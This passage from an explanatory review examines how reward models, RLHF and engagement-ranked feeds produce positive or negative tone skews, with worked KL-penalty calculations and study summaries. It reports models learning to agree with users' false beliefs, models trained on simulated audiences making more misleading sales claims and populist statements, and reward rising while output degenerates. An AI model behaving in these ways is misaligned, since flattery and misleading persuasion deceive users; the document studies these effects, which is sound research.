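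The ten reward models came from RewardBench, a public leaderboard. Nine ranked in its top twenty, and the tenth was the best of the very small ones. Their developers built them from two families of open language models, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama. These models process text as tokens, which include words, pieces of words, symbols and fragments of code. Gemma has about 256,000 tokens and Llama about 128,000. Christian and colleagues had each reward model score every token as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", then sorted the tokens by score.

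Two reward models from the same developer, trained on the same comparisons, ranked words very differently. The Gemma-based model scored "LOVE" highest, at 4.6, and put words about rape, murder and Hitler near the bottom, at about −9.5. The Llama-based model ranked "freedom" first and a fragment of programming code last. Both also gave very low scores to words for some minority groups, probably because those words often appear in answers that raters rejected as unsafe. A very low score can therefore mean that a word refers to something horrible, that it is gibberish, or that it often appears in rejected answers.

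To see how scores depend on valence, the team used a list that rates words from −5 (very negative) to 5 (very positive). For each reward model, they fitted one straight line to the positive words and another to the negative words. Each line's slope is the change in score per step in valence. If the slope were 0.5 for positive words and 0.2 for negative ones, a three-step rise in valence would add 1.5 points among positive words but only 0.6 among negative ones. The scores would then separate "nice" from "wonderful" more clearly than "annoying" from "horrific".

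| Question | Words with the steeper average slope | Models with this pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest thing ever | Positive | 8 of 10 |
| Best thing ever | Positive | 9 of 10 |
| Worst thing ever | Negative | 5 of 10 |

The first two results contrast with the richer vocabulary for bad things that Rozin and Royzman describe in people. This may be because "annoying" and "horrific" are both wrong answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, so how a reward model ranks them matters little. When the question asks for something bad, the differences among bad words matter, and the average pattern reverses. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because only half the models showed the reversal.

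Christian and colleagues also compared the reward models with people. Visitors to the website EloEverything see two items, such as "Bike lane" and "Sliced bread", and choose which they rank higher. About 12,500 visitors had made 1,805,124 choices among some 7,500 items. The reward models scored the same items as answers to a question about the greatest thing, person or concept ever.

The team measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated. It averaged 0.29 between people and reward models. It was 0.19 among the 100 items that people ranked highest and 0.08 among the 100 they ranked lowest. If there are no ties, a reward model ordered two of the top items the same way people did about 60% of the time, and two of the bottom items about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People ranked the Holocaust last, while most of the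 reward models placed it substantially higher.

Agreement is poor at both ends, and the reward models may not be the only cause of the difference between them. Visitors can add items to the site at any time, and some items had been compared only six times. If unpleasant items tend to have fewer comparisons, the human ranking is noisier at the bottom and harder for any model to match. Visitors also saw pictures and chose by personal taste, whereas paid raters judge answers by a developer's instructions.

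### Asking which answer is worse

Christian and colleagues suggest that reward models may distinguish less finely among bad answers because developers ask raters only which answer is better. The formula for learning scores can't produce this effect by itself, because the Bradley–Terry model treats "A is better" and "B is worse" as the same observation. The wording of the question matters only if it changes which answer raters judge better.

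A developer could test this by showing the same pairs of answers to two groups of raters, asking one group which answer is better and the other which is worse. The developer would then train a reward model on each group's choices, keeping everything else the same. If the suggestion is right, the groups will disagree about some pairs, and the model trained on the "worse" choices will distinguish more finely between bad answers. A rival explanation is that raters rarely see two bad answers together. If so, adding such pairs should help even when raters are asked which answer is better.

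One-word answers leave out most of what raters judge. The score for "tumour" gives little idea of how a reward model would score a paragraph that mentions tumours and explains how rarely they cause headaches. Christian and colleagues also searched for longer high-scoring answers, using a program that swaps tokens to raise the score, but mainly with the smallest Gemma-based model. When the question was about the worst thing ever, the highest-scoring long answers it found were claims that there is objectively no such thing. The top one scored 7.7, compared with 9.7 for the top answer about the best thing ever.

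The team thinks this may reflect a general avoidance of negative sentiment, even where the question calls for it. That would be a skew toward the positive, which could leave a user without a necessary warning. But an answer saying that the best thing ever is subjective also scored 9.3, so this reward model may simply score hedging highly on questions of taste. The team didn't formally test how positive and negative questions affect longer answers.

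### What reward models inherit

Two reward models trained on the same human comparisons score love and freedom differently, so the human ratings can't explain the difference. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, traced it to the pretrained language models that the developers started from. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict vast amounts of text.

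The team asked 54 versions of the question and used word lists for two kinds of value. Communion words are about relationships, such as "love" and "family", and agency words are about individual goals, such as "freedom" and "success". For positive questions, Gemma-based reward models ranked communion words higher than Llama-based ones did, and Llama-based ones ranked agency words higher. The language models they were built from showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave these words, even before they were trained to follow instructions.

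The team then trained its own reward models from Gemma and Llama, using the same comparisons and settings for both. The gap between the two was widest at the start. On one dataset, it narrowed for about the first third of training and then stopped changing. Across several datasets, the team needed roughly 100,000 comparisons to make the gap small, and the source of the comparisons mattered little. Reward models based on Alibaba's Qwen language models still differed from the other two after 100,000 comparisons.

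These experiments show that a preference in a reward model needn't come from its raters. The base model can influence a chatbot in two ways, through the reward and through the KL penalty, which keeps the chatbot close to its starting behaviour. The experiments don't show that reward models inherit a valence skew, because love and freedom are both positive.

The 2025 audit gives weak evidence that inheritance could affect valence too. Christian and colleagues found that common words tended to score higher than rare ones, although raters have no obvious reason to reward a word for being common. Positive words are more common than negative ones, so a preference for common words would usually favour them. The effects of frequency and sentiment are hard to separate. For the "best" question, all ten reward models favoured common words, but only two clearly did so after the team adjusted for sentiment,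 compared with eight for the "worst" question.

### What OptimismBench measures

Audits of finished language models come closer to what users experience, but they make causes harder to trace. In OptimismBench, Cho and Koshiyama gave 16 models 60 short scenarios and asked for the probability of success and, separately, of failure. Their score for each pair of answers is equivalent to

score = P(success) + P(failure) − 100

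One scenario describes a student who has attended most classes but finds some topics unfamiliar. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 estimated a 72% chance of passing the exam and, when asked separately, a 20% chance of not passing. These add up to 92%, 8 points short of 100%, so the score is −8, which Cho and Koshiyama classify as pessimistic. Across all the scenarios, however, GPT-5.4 averaged +10.0, which they classify as optimistic.

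Fourteen of the 16 models had positive averages, from +4.2 to +16.6. The other two, both from Anthropic, were Claude Opus 4.6 at −5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at −7.7. Every model repeated the odds correctly when a scenario stated them, so the departures from 100 arise when a model has to make its own estimate.

The score has a serious weakness as a measure of optimism, because it treats success and failure alike. A model that gives a student a 72% chance of passing and a 48% chance of failing scores +20, but a model that reverses those figures gets the same score with a much more pessimistic forecast. A total above 100 shows only that a model gives high probabilities to the outcomes it is asked about, whether good or bad.

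Cho and Koshiyama also report, from a smaller run, how far six models' average estimates of success and failure were from 50. The table gives these as probabilities, along with the difference between them. Some scores differ slightly from the totals because of rounding.

| Model | Average for success | Average for failure | OptimismBench score | Success minus failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3 | 55.8 | +13.1 | +1.5 |
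| GPT-5.4 | 54.2 | 55.5 | +9.7 | −1.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8 | 56.4 | +6.1 | −6.6 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8 | 51.2 | +5.0 | +2.6 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1 | 55.6 | +3.8 | −7.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4 | 48.9 | −7.7 | −5.5 |

Four of the six models gave failure a higher average probability than success. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini Pro 3.1, which OptimismBench classes as optimistic, lean further toward failure than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which it classes as pessimistic. This undercuts the headline claim that most models are optimistic, but it doesn't show which models are too pessimistic, because the scenarios are invented and have no true odds.

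The same problem affects a small additional test with seven models. All seven looked optimistic when they rated how significant opportunities and risks were, but six looked cautious when they rated how strongly they would recommend acting and not acting. The formula makes a model look optimistic if it rates both the opportunity and the risk as important, and cautious if it gives only weak recommendations for both acting and not acting.

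### Before and after post-training

Cho and Koshiyama also compared eleven models before and after post-training, which covers everything developers do to a model after pretraining. This comparison is a better test of causes because both versions of each model share the same design and pretraining.

| Family | Pairs | Change in score after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 5 | −5.6 to −16.2 |
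| Llama | 4 | +15.2 to +40.9 |
| Gemma | 1 | +53.5 |
| Mistral | 1 | −2.8 |

Post-training lowered the scores of all five Qwen models and raised those of all four Llama models. The sizes of some shifts are less certain, because before post-training the Mistral model gave a usable answer only 11% of the time and the two larger Llama models about 60% of the time. The Llama scores may have risen because the models called outcomes of any kind likely more often, which would be closer to agreeableness than to optimism.

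The comparison can't isolate the effect of human ratings, because post-training combines several methods. Developers may train a model to imitate written examples, train it on preference comparisons, and reward it for answers that a program can check. Cho and Koshiyama suggest that Qwen's training put more weight on truthfulness and robustness, and Llama's on helpfulness. They also note that Gemma 2 learned from the outputs of a larger model, so its shift, the largest in the comparison, might owe little directly to human raters. They present these explanations as hypotheses.

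To isolate the effect of people's comparisons, a developer would have to save one copy of the model just before it learns from them and another just after. Comparing the two copies' estimates for success and failure separately, rather than summed, would also show whether any change was in valence.

### How a gain or a loss would feel

Marks and Vollberg measured valence more directly, by asking models about gains and losses of the same size. Nine post-trained models rated how winning or losing each sum would feel, from −50 (very unhappy) to 50 (very happy). Most of the sums were small, between £0.20 and £12. The ratings show how the models connect events with words and numbers for feelings, but they are not evidence that the models feel anything.

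When each outcome appeared in a separate prompt, eight of the nine models rated gains more strongly than equal losses. The effect was largest in Gemini 3 Flash, which rated the larger gains at almost 50 and equally large losses at about −25. The ninth model, Llama 3.1 70B, rated losses more strongly for sums below about £2 and gains more strongly above that. People in a similar experiment had rated gains and losses about equally, so the models' ratings leaned positive compared with people's.

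The lean toward gains mostly disappeared when models could compare outcomes. When Marks and Vollberg had two of the models, GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5, rate all the sums in one prompt, the ratings became almost proportional to the amounts of money. GPT-5 nano no longer favoured gains, and Kimi K2.5 rated losses slightly more strongly than gains. In a version of the task about share prices, the models also favoured gains when outcomes appeared alone, but showed no clear lean either way when they could compare them.

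Rating all the outcomes together also changed the answer format from a single number to a list. The format is unlikely to be the whole reason for the shift toward proportionality, because the ratings also moved partway there when the models rated outcomes one at a time with their earlier ratings in view.

All nine models also chose between gambles and sure sums. Their loss aversion coefficients (λ) ranged from 0.88 to 1.59, compared with about 1.96 in the largest meta-analysis of people. These lower values are evidence that language models don't simply copy human loss aversion, and they suggest that a bias found in separate ratings may not affect decisions.

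The result may matter when developers use a language model instead of people to grade answers. A model that grades one answer at a time might favour good news more than one that compares two answers side by side. Marks and Vollberg tested only money and share prices, but a developer could easily check for this effect in grading by having the same model grade calm and alarming answers both ways.

Llama 3.1 405B, the one model tested without any post-training, rated a £5 gain at 41 on average and a £5 loss at −32, so the lean toward gains can exist before any rater has judged the model's answers. This evidence is preliminary because the data came from an earlier round with slightly different prompts, only 62% of the simulated participants showed the pattern, and the provider withdrew the model before researchers could repeat the test.

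### Retelling good and bad news

The best evidence that language models can favour negative content comes from retelling experiments. In *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) had the January 2023 version of ChatGPT summarise stories from earlier experiments with people, then summarise each summary, then summarise the result once more.

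In one story, a girl flying to Australia is moved to business class but has to sit near a man with "a nasty cold". The share of bad events that ChatGPT kept was about 12 percentage points higher than the share of good ones. When it interpreted ambiguous details, such as a man taking an old woman's bag, it mostly chose the unpleasant reading. People had shown the same tendencies with the same story.

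Threats had a much larger advantage. In another task, ChatGPT summarised a report on running shoes for a friend who was thinking of buying them. It kept statements about dangers, such as sprained ankles, about 52 percentage points more often than other statements. It kept complaints that involved no danger, such as smelly fabric, only 7 points more often than neutral facts. This fits the precaution view, since a buyer has good reason to want the warning about ankles more than the rest.

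Each experiment used only five chains of retellings, and the comparison of good and bad events used a single story. Most of the change happened in the first summary, so one ordinary request for a summary could be enough to produce the bias.

Later tests don't show a general drift toward the negative. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) passed 20 texts through 50 retellings by each of six models. They measured tone with a word-based tool and toxicity (rude or disrespectful language) with a classifier. Toxicity quickly fell to almost zero. Tone changed little when the models only rephrased the text. When the models could continue the text or take inspiration from it, the results tended to settle at a more positive tone than rephrased texts did, though tone varied by model and was lowest for a small Llama model.

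Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, took social media posts about changing jobs and had Gemini 3.0 Flash pass them on 100 times. Another language model rated the posts' valence from 1 (very negative) to 7 (very positive). Angry posts rose from 1.3 to 2.2, disgusted posts rose from 1.0 to about neutral, and joyful posts stayed near the top of the scale. But in a separate test of emotional intensity, posts that began moderately positive mostly drifted down toward neutral, so the model seems to have weakened emotion as well as made posts more positive.

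The biggest change came after 100 retellings for other AI systems, when Ghafouri and Ferrara asked the model to share each post with a human reader. Before that single rewrite, 96% of the anxious posts were still mainly anxious. Afterwards, only 27% were, and 55% had become mainly hopeful. The share of angry posts that were still angry fell from 94% to 59%. The researchers think the mention of a human reader brought out the model's training to be helpful, which made its rewrites more positive. This is plausible, but they didn't test a version of the model without that training.

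These results do not necessarily contradict the 2023 experiment. Acerbi and Stubbersfield counted which facts survived, while the later studies mainly measured tone and emotion. A model could keep every warning sign in the alarming headache answer but retell it in a soothing tone. The later studies also used newer models, different texts and different instructions, and neither tested again whether bad events survive better than good ones. So it is unclear whether current models still keep more of the bad news than the good when they summarise.

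### From the text or from the ratings?

Acerbi and Stubbersfield attribute ChatGPT's bias to its training text, where threats and bad news are likely to be common because people prefer to pass them on. They mention human feedback only as an addition in GPT-4, but OpenAI had already used RLHF to train the first ChatGPT. Their experiment therefore can't rule out human feedback as a source of the bias.

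Models without post-training provide stronger evidence that the pretraining text matters. The base Llama model in Marks and Vollberg's data already rated gains more strongly than losses. Perez and colleagues compared two instruction-trained models with their base versions and found no marked difference in the tone that texts settled at after repeated retelling. The values that reward models inherit were also already present after pretraining.

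The evidence on how post-training affects valence is weaker. Cho and Koshiyama show that post-training can greatly change probability estimates, but their score doesn't separate good outcomes from bad ones. The hopeful rewrites for human readers are consistent with the mild preference for cheerful answers in Arena votes, but they could equally come from example answers that a developer wrote or selected.

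On this evidence, pretraining text is at least one source of the positive lean. Human ratings probably contribute too, but this is unproven. The evidence that ratings contribute to a negative lean is weaker still, which is a problem for the view that models inherit negativity bias from human ratings. The one clear negative lean appeared in an early chatbot's summaries, and much of that effect was a preference for safety warnings.

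The text that models learn from also reflects human responses. News sites have long chosen headlines for the clicks they attract, and those headlines end up on the web pages used for training. A model never trained on clicks may therefore still pick up some of their effects before its developer collects any ratings.

To tell whether a bias comes from the pretraining text or the ratings, a developer could train two copies of a pretrained model on the same pairs of answers, one with the raters' real choices and the other with choices balanced for tone. A bias that appeared in both copies and in the original model would probably come from the text, while one that appeared only in the copy trained on the real choices would come from the ratings.

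## How training enlarges a small skew

Raters who pick the gloomier of two otherwise matched answers 52% of the time have almost no preference between them. A model trained on their choices can end up gloomy most of the time, because training maximizes reward rather than matching how often raters chose each kind of answer.

### From a reward gap to a change in behaviour

RLHF with a KL penalty looks for the model that maximises

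average reward − η × KL divergence from the starting model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the exact solution, and *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives it in a few lines. Suppose training has already found the best possible model. Moving a little probability from one answer to another can no longer improve the total, so the net benefit of extra probability must be the same for every answer. Apart from a constant, that net benefit is

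reward − η × log(trained probability / starting probability)

Setting this to the same number for all answers and solving for the trained probability gives

trained probability = starting probability × exp(reward / η) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is the same for every answer to a given question, so it cancels out when two kinds of answer are compared. If every gloomy answer scores the same amount more than every calm one, then

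odds of a gloomy answer after training = odds before training × exp(reward gap / η)

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) shows that this has the same form as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief. The starting model gives the prior odds, and the reward acts as the evidence. A smaller η gives the same evidence more weight.

### What a 52% preference becomes

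Suppose 20% of a model's answers are gloomy before training, so the odds of a gloomy answer are 0.25. If raters choose the gloomier of two matched answers 52% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model with β set to 1 gives a reward gap of log(52/48), or about 0.08. At η = 0.1, training multiplies the odds by exp(0.8), about 2.2, and the gloomy share rises to 36%. At η = 0.02, training multiplies the odds by about 55, and the share rises to 93%.

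The table repeats the calculation for raters who lean slightly the other way and for a headline writer whose reward is the logarithm of the click-through rate. For headlines, "gloomy" means one extra negative word, which raised clicks by 2.3% on Upworthy.

| Source of the reward | Reward gap | Gloomy share at η = 1 | At η = 0.1 | At η = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters pick the gloomier answer 52% of the time | 0.08 | 21% | 36% | 93% |
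| Raters pick the gloomier answer 48% of the time | −0.08 | 19% | 10% | 0.5% |
| One extra negative word in a headline | 0.023 | 20% | 24% | 44% |

These figures are only illustrations, because they assume that gloomy and calm answers differ only in tone, that the reward model has learned the gap exactly, and that training reaches the ideal solution. The values of η also depend on the scale of the reward, since doubling every score has the same effect as halving η. But the values in the table aren't extreme. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, recommend a default of 0.1, and a range from 0.01 to 0.5, for a setting that works much like η in their training method.

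At η = 1, training multiplies the starting odds by the odds of the vote. A model that began with equal shares of gloomy and calm answers would end at 52% gloomy, matching the raters. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) uses this two-answer case to show that the starting model's preferences carry over into the trained model. When the starting model is very lopsided, its preferences can completely outweigh the raters'.

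When η is below 1, training enlarges a majority among raters by raising the odds of their vote to the power 1/η. Odds of 52 to 48 are raised to the 10th power at η = 0.1 and to the 50th at η = 0.02. The result also depends on how often the starting model gave the gloomy answer, as the table shows. At η = 0.1, the trained model gives the calm answer 64% of the time, even though most raters prefer the gloomy one. If only 1% of the starting model's answers had been gloomy, training would have raised that share to 2%.

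Collecting more votes doesn't remove this kind of error. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) separates error caused by limited data and imperfect training from error caused by the objective itself. The second kind can remain even with unlimited data, because the model that maximises penalised reward may not answer in the proportions people want.

### Where real training departs from the formula

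Training only approximates the ideal solution, and it can concentrate on a few kinds of answer more than the formula implies. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses rewards that only mark an output as valid or invalid. If the network can't represent the ideal mixture of outputs, a small η pushes it toward repeating the same few valid outputs.

Training can enlarge a skew even when the reward doesn't favour it. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) studies models rewarded by a program that checks their answers. All correct solutions earn the same reward, but the model learns only from the ones it produces, so common solutions get more reinforcement and become more common. Rare solutions then appear so seldom that training can hardly bring them back.

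If tone behaves the same way, a model that starts out mostly calm could become almost entirely calm even though raters have no preference about tone. This would be a positive skew that human bias didn't cause. However, the analysis is about ways of solving a problem, not tone. A strong KL penalty would also keep the model closer to its original mix of tones.

### The condition for amplification

The formula treats all gloomy answers as equally good, but real answers vary in quality. Shapira and colleagues work out the effect of this variation. Their analysis covers any measurable feature of an answer, and they apply it to agreement with a user's false belief.

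Shapira and colleagues link the raters' bias to the model's behaviour in two steps. The reward model must first learn to favour agreement, which it can do only from comparisons between an answer that agrees with the user and one that corrects the user. For each such pair, they take the log-odds that raters choose the agreeing answer, then average these over the pairs the starting model would produce. If the Bradley–Terry model fits the raters' choices and this average is above zero, the learned reward is higher for agreement on average. If the fit is imperfect, the average must be large enough to outweigh the error.

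The effect of training on that reward depends on η. When η is very large, agreement becomes more common if agreeing answers have the higher average reward. When η is smaller, the effect depends on the average of exp(reward/η) for each kind of answer. The highest-scoring answers mostly determine that average, so a few exceptionally well-rewarded answers can reverse the result.

Both steps also apply to gloom, and they show why a vote share of 52% isn't enough to predict what training will do. Suppose all calm answers are equally good. Nine in ten gloomy answers beat a calm one 57% of the time, and the tenth is so bleak that it wins only 5% of the time. Gloomy answers still win about 52% of the votes overall. But in log-odds, the tenth answer's losses outweigh the other nine's wins, and the average is −0.04, so extremely light training would make the model very slightly less gloomy.

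At η = 0.1, by contrast, training nearly eliminates the bleakest answers but promotes the other gloomy ones, and the gloomy share rises from 20% to about 79%. It reached only 36% when the same vote share was spread evenly over all gloomy answers. To predict a skew, a developer therefore needs the rewards of many individual answers, especially the best of each tone.

To test their account, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they had a language model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. On about 30 to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers grew, the kept answer agreed with the user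 more often on questions where agreement had scored higher, and less often where correction had scored higher.

Nobody has reported an equivalent figure for gloomy and calm answers, and the 30 to 40% can't be used in its place, because rewards might favour agreement often and gloom hardly ever. The available evidence on tone suggests that training would make negative answers less common. In Caoui's analysis of Arena votes, a negative tone had a coefficient of −0.337 relative to a neutral one. If a reward model learned that gap exactly, training at η = 0.1 would cut the share of negative answers from 20% to less than 1%. This calculation is as idealised as the earlier ones, but it shows that the mechanism can support the inheritance view only if raters favour negative answers in the first place.

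Tone differs from agreement in two other ways. Shapira and colleagues count agreement only when the user is wrong, so any increase is a fault. But a gloomier answer may be more accurate, and the formula doesn't distinguish a valence skew from an improvement. Agreement also follows the user's view, so training can strengthen it without changing the average tone, whereas a reward for gloom would make every answer gloomier.

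Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that people who rate answers to their own questions reward agreement more than independent raters do, because they are more likely to hold the mistaken belief expressed in the question. If the same is true of mood, a frightened person who asked about their own headache would be worse than a stranger at judging how alarming the answer should be. Neither the conjecture nor its extension to mood has been tested.

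### Training on a simulated audience

Experiments that train language models on an audience's reactions show what happens outside the idealised calculation. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about real news articles. In each task, they instructed the models to stay faithful to the source.

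For each item, the model wrote two versions. A simulated audience of 20 characters, all played by GPT-4o-mini, gave their thoughts and chose the version they would buy, vote for or "like". El and Zou then trained the model to imitate the version that most of the characters chose. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the characters' thoughts.

The gains were modest. With text feedback, the trained models beat their original versions in 50.5% to 57.5% of contests, depending on the model and the task. El and Zou tested one of the trained models on people, who chose its product descriptions over the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%, almost exactly the figure the simulated audience had predicted. El and Zou didn't repeat the human test for campaign statements or news posts.

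GPT-4o checked the messages for five kinds of harm. The table gives the percentage of messages with each kind before and after training with text feedback. The last column gives the relative change in a repeat of the experiment, averaged over both models and both training methods. In the repeat, the simulated audience had only demographic profiles, such as age and income, instead of short biographies.

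| Problem | Qwen, before and after | Llama, before and after | Change with the other audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading sales claims | 0.9%, 1.3% | 2.3%, 2.6% | +18% |
| Populist language in campaigns | 26.7%, 29.9% | 23.0%, 25.0% | +19% |
| Unsupported numbers in campaigns | 5.7%, 7.2% | 5.1%, 6.4% | 0% |
| Encouraging unsafe acts in posts | 1.6%, 1.9% | 1.0%, 1.4% | −6% |
| Unsupported numbers in posts | 1.7%, 4.8% | 7.8%, 5.5% | +9% |

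Of the five problems El and Zou measured, only misleading sales claims and populist language rose for both models with both audiences. Unsupported numbers nearly tripled in Qwen's posts but fell in Llama's, and two of the problems didn't increase on average with one of the audiences. El and Zou's conclusion that competing for an audience consistently makes models less trustworthy is therefore too strong for these results.

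None of the five checks measured negative tone. The closest was the check for populist language, which looked for phrases such as "the system is broken". In one example, the original model described a candidate as a "powerful defender of our Constitution", while the trained model described the candidate as an opponent of "the radical progressive left's assault" on it. The new wording is hostile toward a rival group. Rasmussen and colleagues found that Upworthy headlines gained far more clicks from negativity about other groups than from negativity about the reader's own. But the audience that rewarded the candidate's new wording was a language model, so its preference may reflect its own training rather than the preferences of human readers.

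The training method also limits what the experiment can show about amplification, because El and Zou used a single round of imitation, with no reward model and no repeated optimisation. A majority vote enlarges a preference a little. If 20 people decide independently and each has a 52% chance of choosing the gloomier message, the majority will choose it about 57% of the time. Imitating the winners would then raise a 20% share of gloomy messages to about 22%, well short of the 36% in the earlier example, though many rounds could raise it much further.

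### Training on advertising clicks

Meta's advertising model was trained with a learned reward and a KL penalty, so it comes closer to the process the formula describes. Jiang and colleagues trained its reward model on about 7 million pairs of human-written ads, each shown at least 2,000 times. In the live test, the click-through rate rose from about 3.1% to 3.3%, and advertisers created 18.5% more variations of their ads, which suggests they liked what the model wrote.

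The side effects the team describes were faults in the writing. The model tended to write too much, so the team added a penalty for length. When training went on too long, the reward kept rising while the text became repetitive or irrelevant. The team used a small number of human judgements and another reward model, trained on separate data, to choose when to stop.

The live test measured clicks, views and the number of ads and variations, but not tone, so the higher click-through rate is no evidence that the ads became gloomier or more alarming. Advertisers also had to approve every suggestion before Facebook showed it, and a garden furniture shop, for example, would probably reject a frightening one.

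The way the team turned clicks into rewards could still enlarge a small skew. They tried a reward model that predicted each ad's click-through rate, but it was worse at telling similar texts apart than one trained on which text in a pair had won. Recording only winners changes the size of the gap. In the Upworthy example, an extra negative word adds 0.023 to the logarithm of the click-through rate. A headline with that word would also win about 55 of 100 tests against an otherwise equal headline, which a Bradley–Terry model would turn into a reward gap of 0.2. At η = 0.1, a gap of 0.2 would raise the gloomy share from 20% to 65%, while a gap of 0.023 would raise it to 24%.

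More traffic makes the difference larger. With ten times as many showings per headline, chance would hide the small advantage less often, and the more negative headline would win about 65 tests in 100. The reward gap would be 0.6 and the share of gloomy headlines about 99%, even though readers' behaviour hadn't changed. Actual ads differ in many ways besides tone, so the outcome of each pair depends less on one word. Jiang and colleagues' reward model picked the winner of unfamiliar pairs only about 57% of the time. Even so, a developer who trains on winners should expect the size of a learned skew to depend on how much traffic each test received.

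### A training rule with its own asymmetry

A training rule can add its own asymmetry to those from people and the starting model by weighting bad examples more or less heavily than good ones. The clearest case is Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which Ethayarajh and colleagues based on prospect theory. It learns from single answers labelled desirable or undesirable, for instance by a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and needs no comparisons between answers.

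Prospect theory has one loss aversion coefficient, λ. KTO replaces it with a weight for desirable answers, λ_D, and another for undesirable ones, λ_U. Both are 1 by default, so despite its name, KTO doesn't copy the human tendency to mind losses more than gains. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving the desirable examples between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of the undesirable ones. In a dataset with ten bad answers for every good one, each good answer would then count 10 to 15 times as much as a bad one.

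They chose that range by experiment. Halving λ_D, which doubles the relative weight of bad answers, cut a model's score on a set of difficult reasoning tasks from 52.6 to 30.5. Doubling λ_D cut its score on school mathematics problems from 53.5 to 43.0. In line with the precaution view, they suggest giving bad examples more weight for tasks such as preventing toxic language, where avoiding the worst outputs matters most.

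The weights concern bad answers, not answers about bad things, but they can still change a model's tone. Take the earlier illustration in which the calm headache answer gets 9 thumbs up and 5 down, and the alarming one gets 8 up and 10 down. At the start of KTO training, the push on each answer is proportional to

λ_D × thumbs up − λ_U × thumbs down

With equal weights, the calm answer scores +4 and the alarming one −2, a difference of 6. If the developer doubles λ_U, the scores become −1 and −12, a difference of 11. The model now shifts away from alarming answers much faster, although every user pressed the same button as before. If users had mostly complained about missing warnings, the same change would have pushed the model toward alarming answers.

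KTO could also make a skew hard to undo, because an example has less influence the further the model's probability for it moves from where it started, in either direction. Ethayarajh and colleagues see this as an advantage, since a praised answer that the model has learned to avoid may be mislabelled. But if earlier training has nearly eliminated gloomy answers, later praise for a justified one will have little effect.

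### Rankings that change what they measure

All these calculations treat people's responses as fixed. In a news feed, the ranking determines what people see, and their clicks become the data for the next ranking. People click more on whatever is at the top. Suppose the top position doubles an item's clicks, and a feed puts the headline with the extra negative word there. That headline would get about 2.05 times as many clicks as the other one, although its wording alone raises clicks by only 2.3%. A system that ignores position would learn a gap of 0.72 instead of 0.023.

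The loop has no built-in preference for bad news. If the calm headline had started at the top, the system would have learned that calm headlines are much better. A small negativity bias matters mainly because it can put the negative headline on top, either at the start or gradually over many rankings. Upworthy's tests avoided this problem by showing headlines at random.

Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio (2025), in *Ranking for Engagement*, model such a loop mathematically for political news. A platform ranks items by popularity, counting each click as one point and each like or share as some other number. Users tend to click on items that match their views and on items near the top. They like or share only items close to their own position, and people with extreme views do so more readily.

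When the platform gives likes and shares more weight in its ranking, engagement rises and extreme items move up. More people then see and click on those items, and the news people read becomes less accurate on average. Tailoring the ranking to each user increases polarisation further but has little effect on accuracy. In this model the skew comes from which users like and share items, so it would arise even if nobody had a negativity bias.

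Germano and colleagues looked for the same effect in Facebook's early 2018 update, which gave more weight to shares and reactions. They used surveys from Italy and the United States to compare people who got political news online, particularly from Facebook, with people who didn't. After the update, the people who got political news online became more likely to report extreme political positions and showed more hostility toward the other side.

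By contrast, Germano and colleagues report that in randomised experiments before the 2020 American election, switching off Facebook's ranking algorithm or reshared posts for some users changed what they saw and did on the site, but had no significant effect on their political attitudes. They suggest that three months was too short, and that altering the feeds of a few users misses what happens when everybody's feed changes. Both explanations are plausible, but a survey comparison can't rule out other changes in 2018 that affected internet users more than other people. Neither the model nor the surveys measure negative tone, though hostility between political groups is a related outcome.

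Jiang and colleagues trained Meta's advertising model once, on past results for text written by people, so it had not learned from the results of its own ads. They propose adding those results to its training so that it can pick up new trends. Each version would then learn from ads that the previous version had helped to write.

Chatbots have a similar loop without any ranking, because raters can compare only the answers that the current model produces. If early training makes nearly every answer cheerful, few later comparisons will include a sober one, and the developer will have little chance to learn that some users would have preferred it.

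## Whether people want what they click on

A model that becomes mostly gloomy after training has a valence skew only if people would not, on reflection, want that much gloom. Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which they infer from what people do, from stated preferences, which are what people say they want. A reward learned from clicks relies on revealed preferences. If people click on alarming or angry material and then say they don't want it, the reward may track something other than what they want.

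### An audit of Twitter's ranking

In early 2023, Twitter (now X) ordered posts largely by how likely each user was to engage with them, for example by replying, reposting or lingering. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared this ranking with the newest posts from the accounts a person follows. Over two weeks in February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American users through a crowd-working site. A browser extension copied the first ten posts Twitter's ranking would have shown each user, and the researchers collected the ten most recent posts at the same time. Participants then answered questions about both sets, mixed in random order.

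Users choose which accounts to follow, so a feed may be angry only because the user likes angry accounts. Comparing the ranked posts with the newest posts from followed accounts largely rules out that explanation. The table gives the differences in standard deviations.

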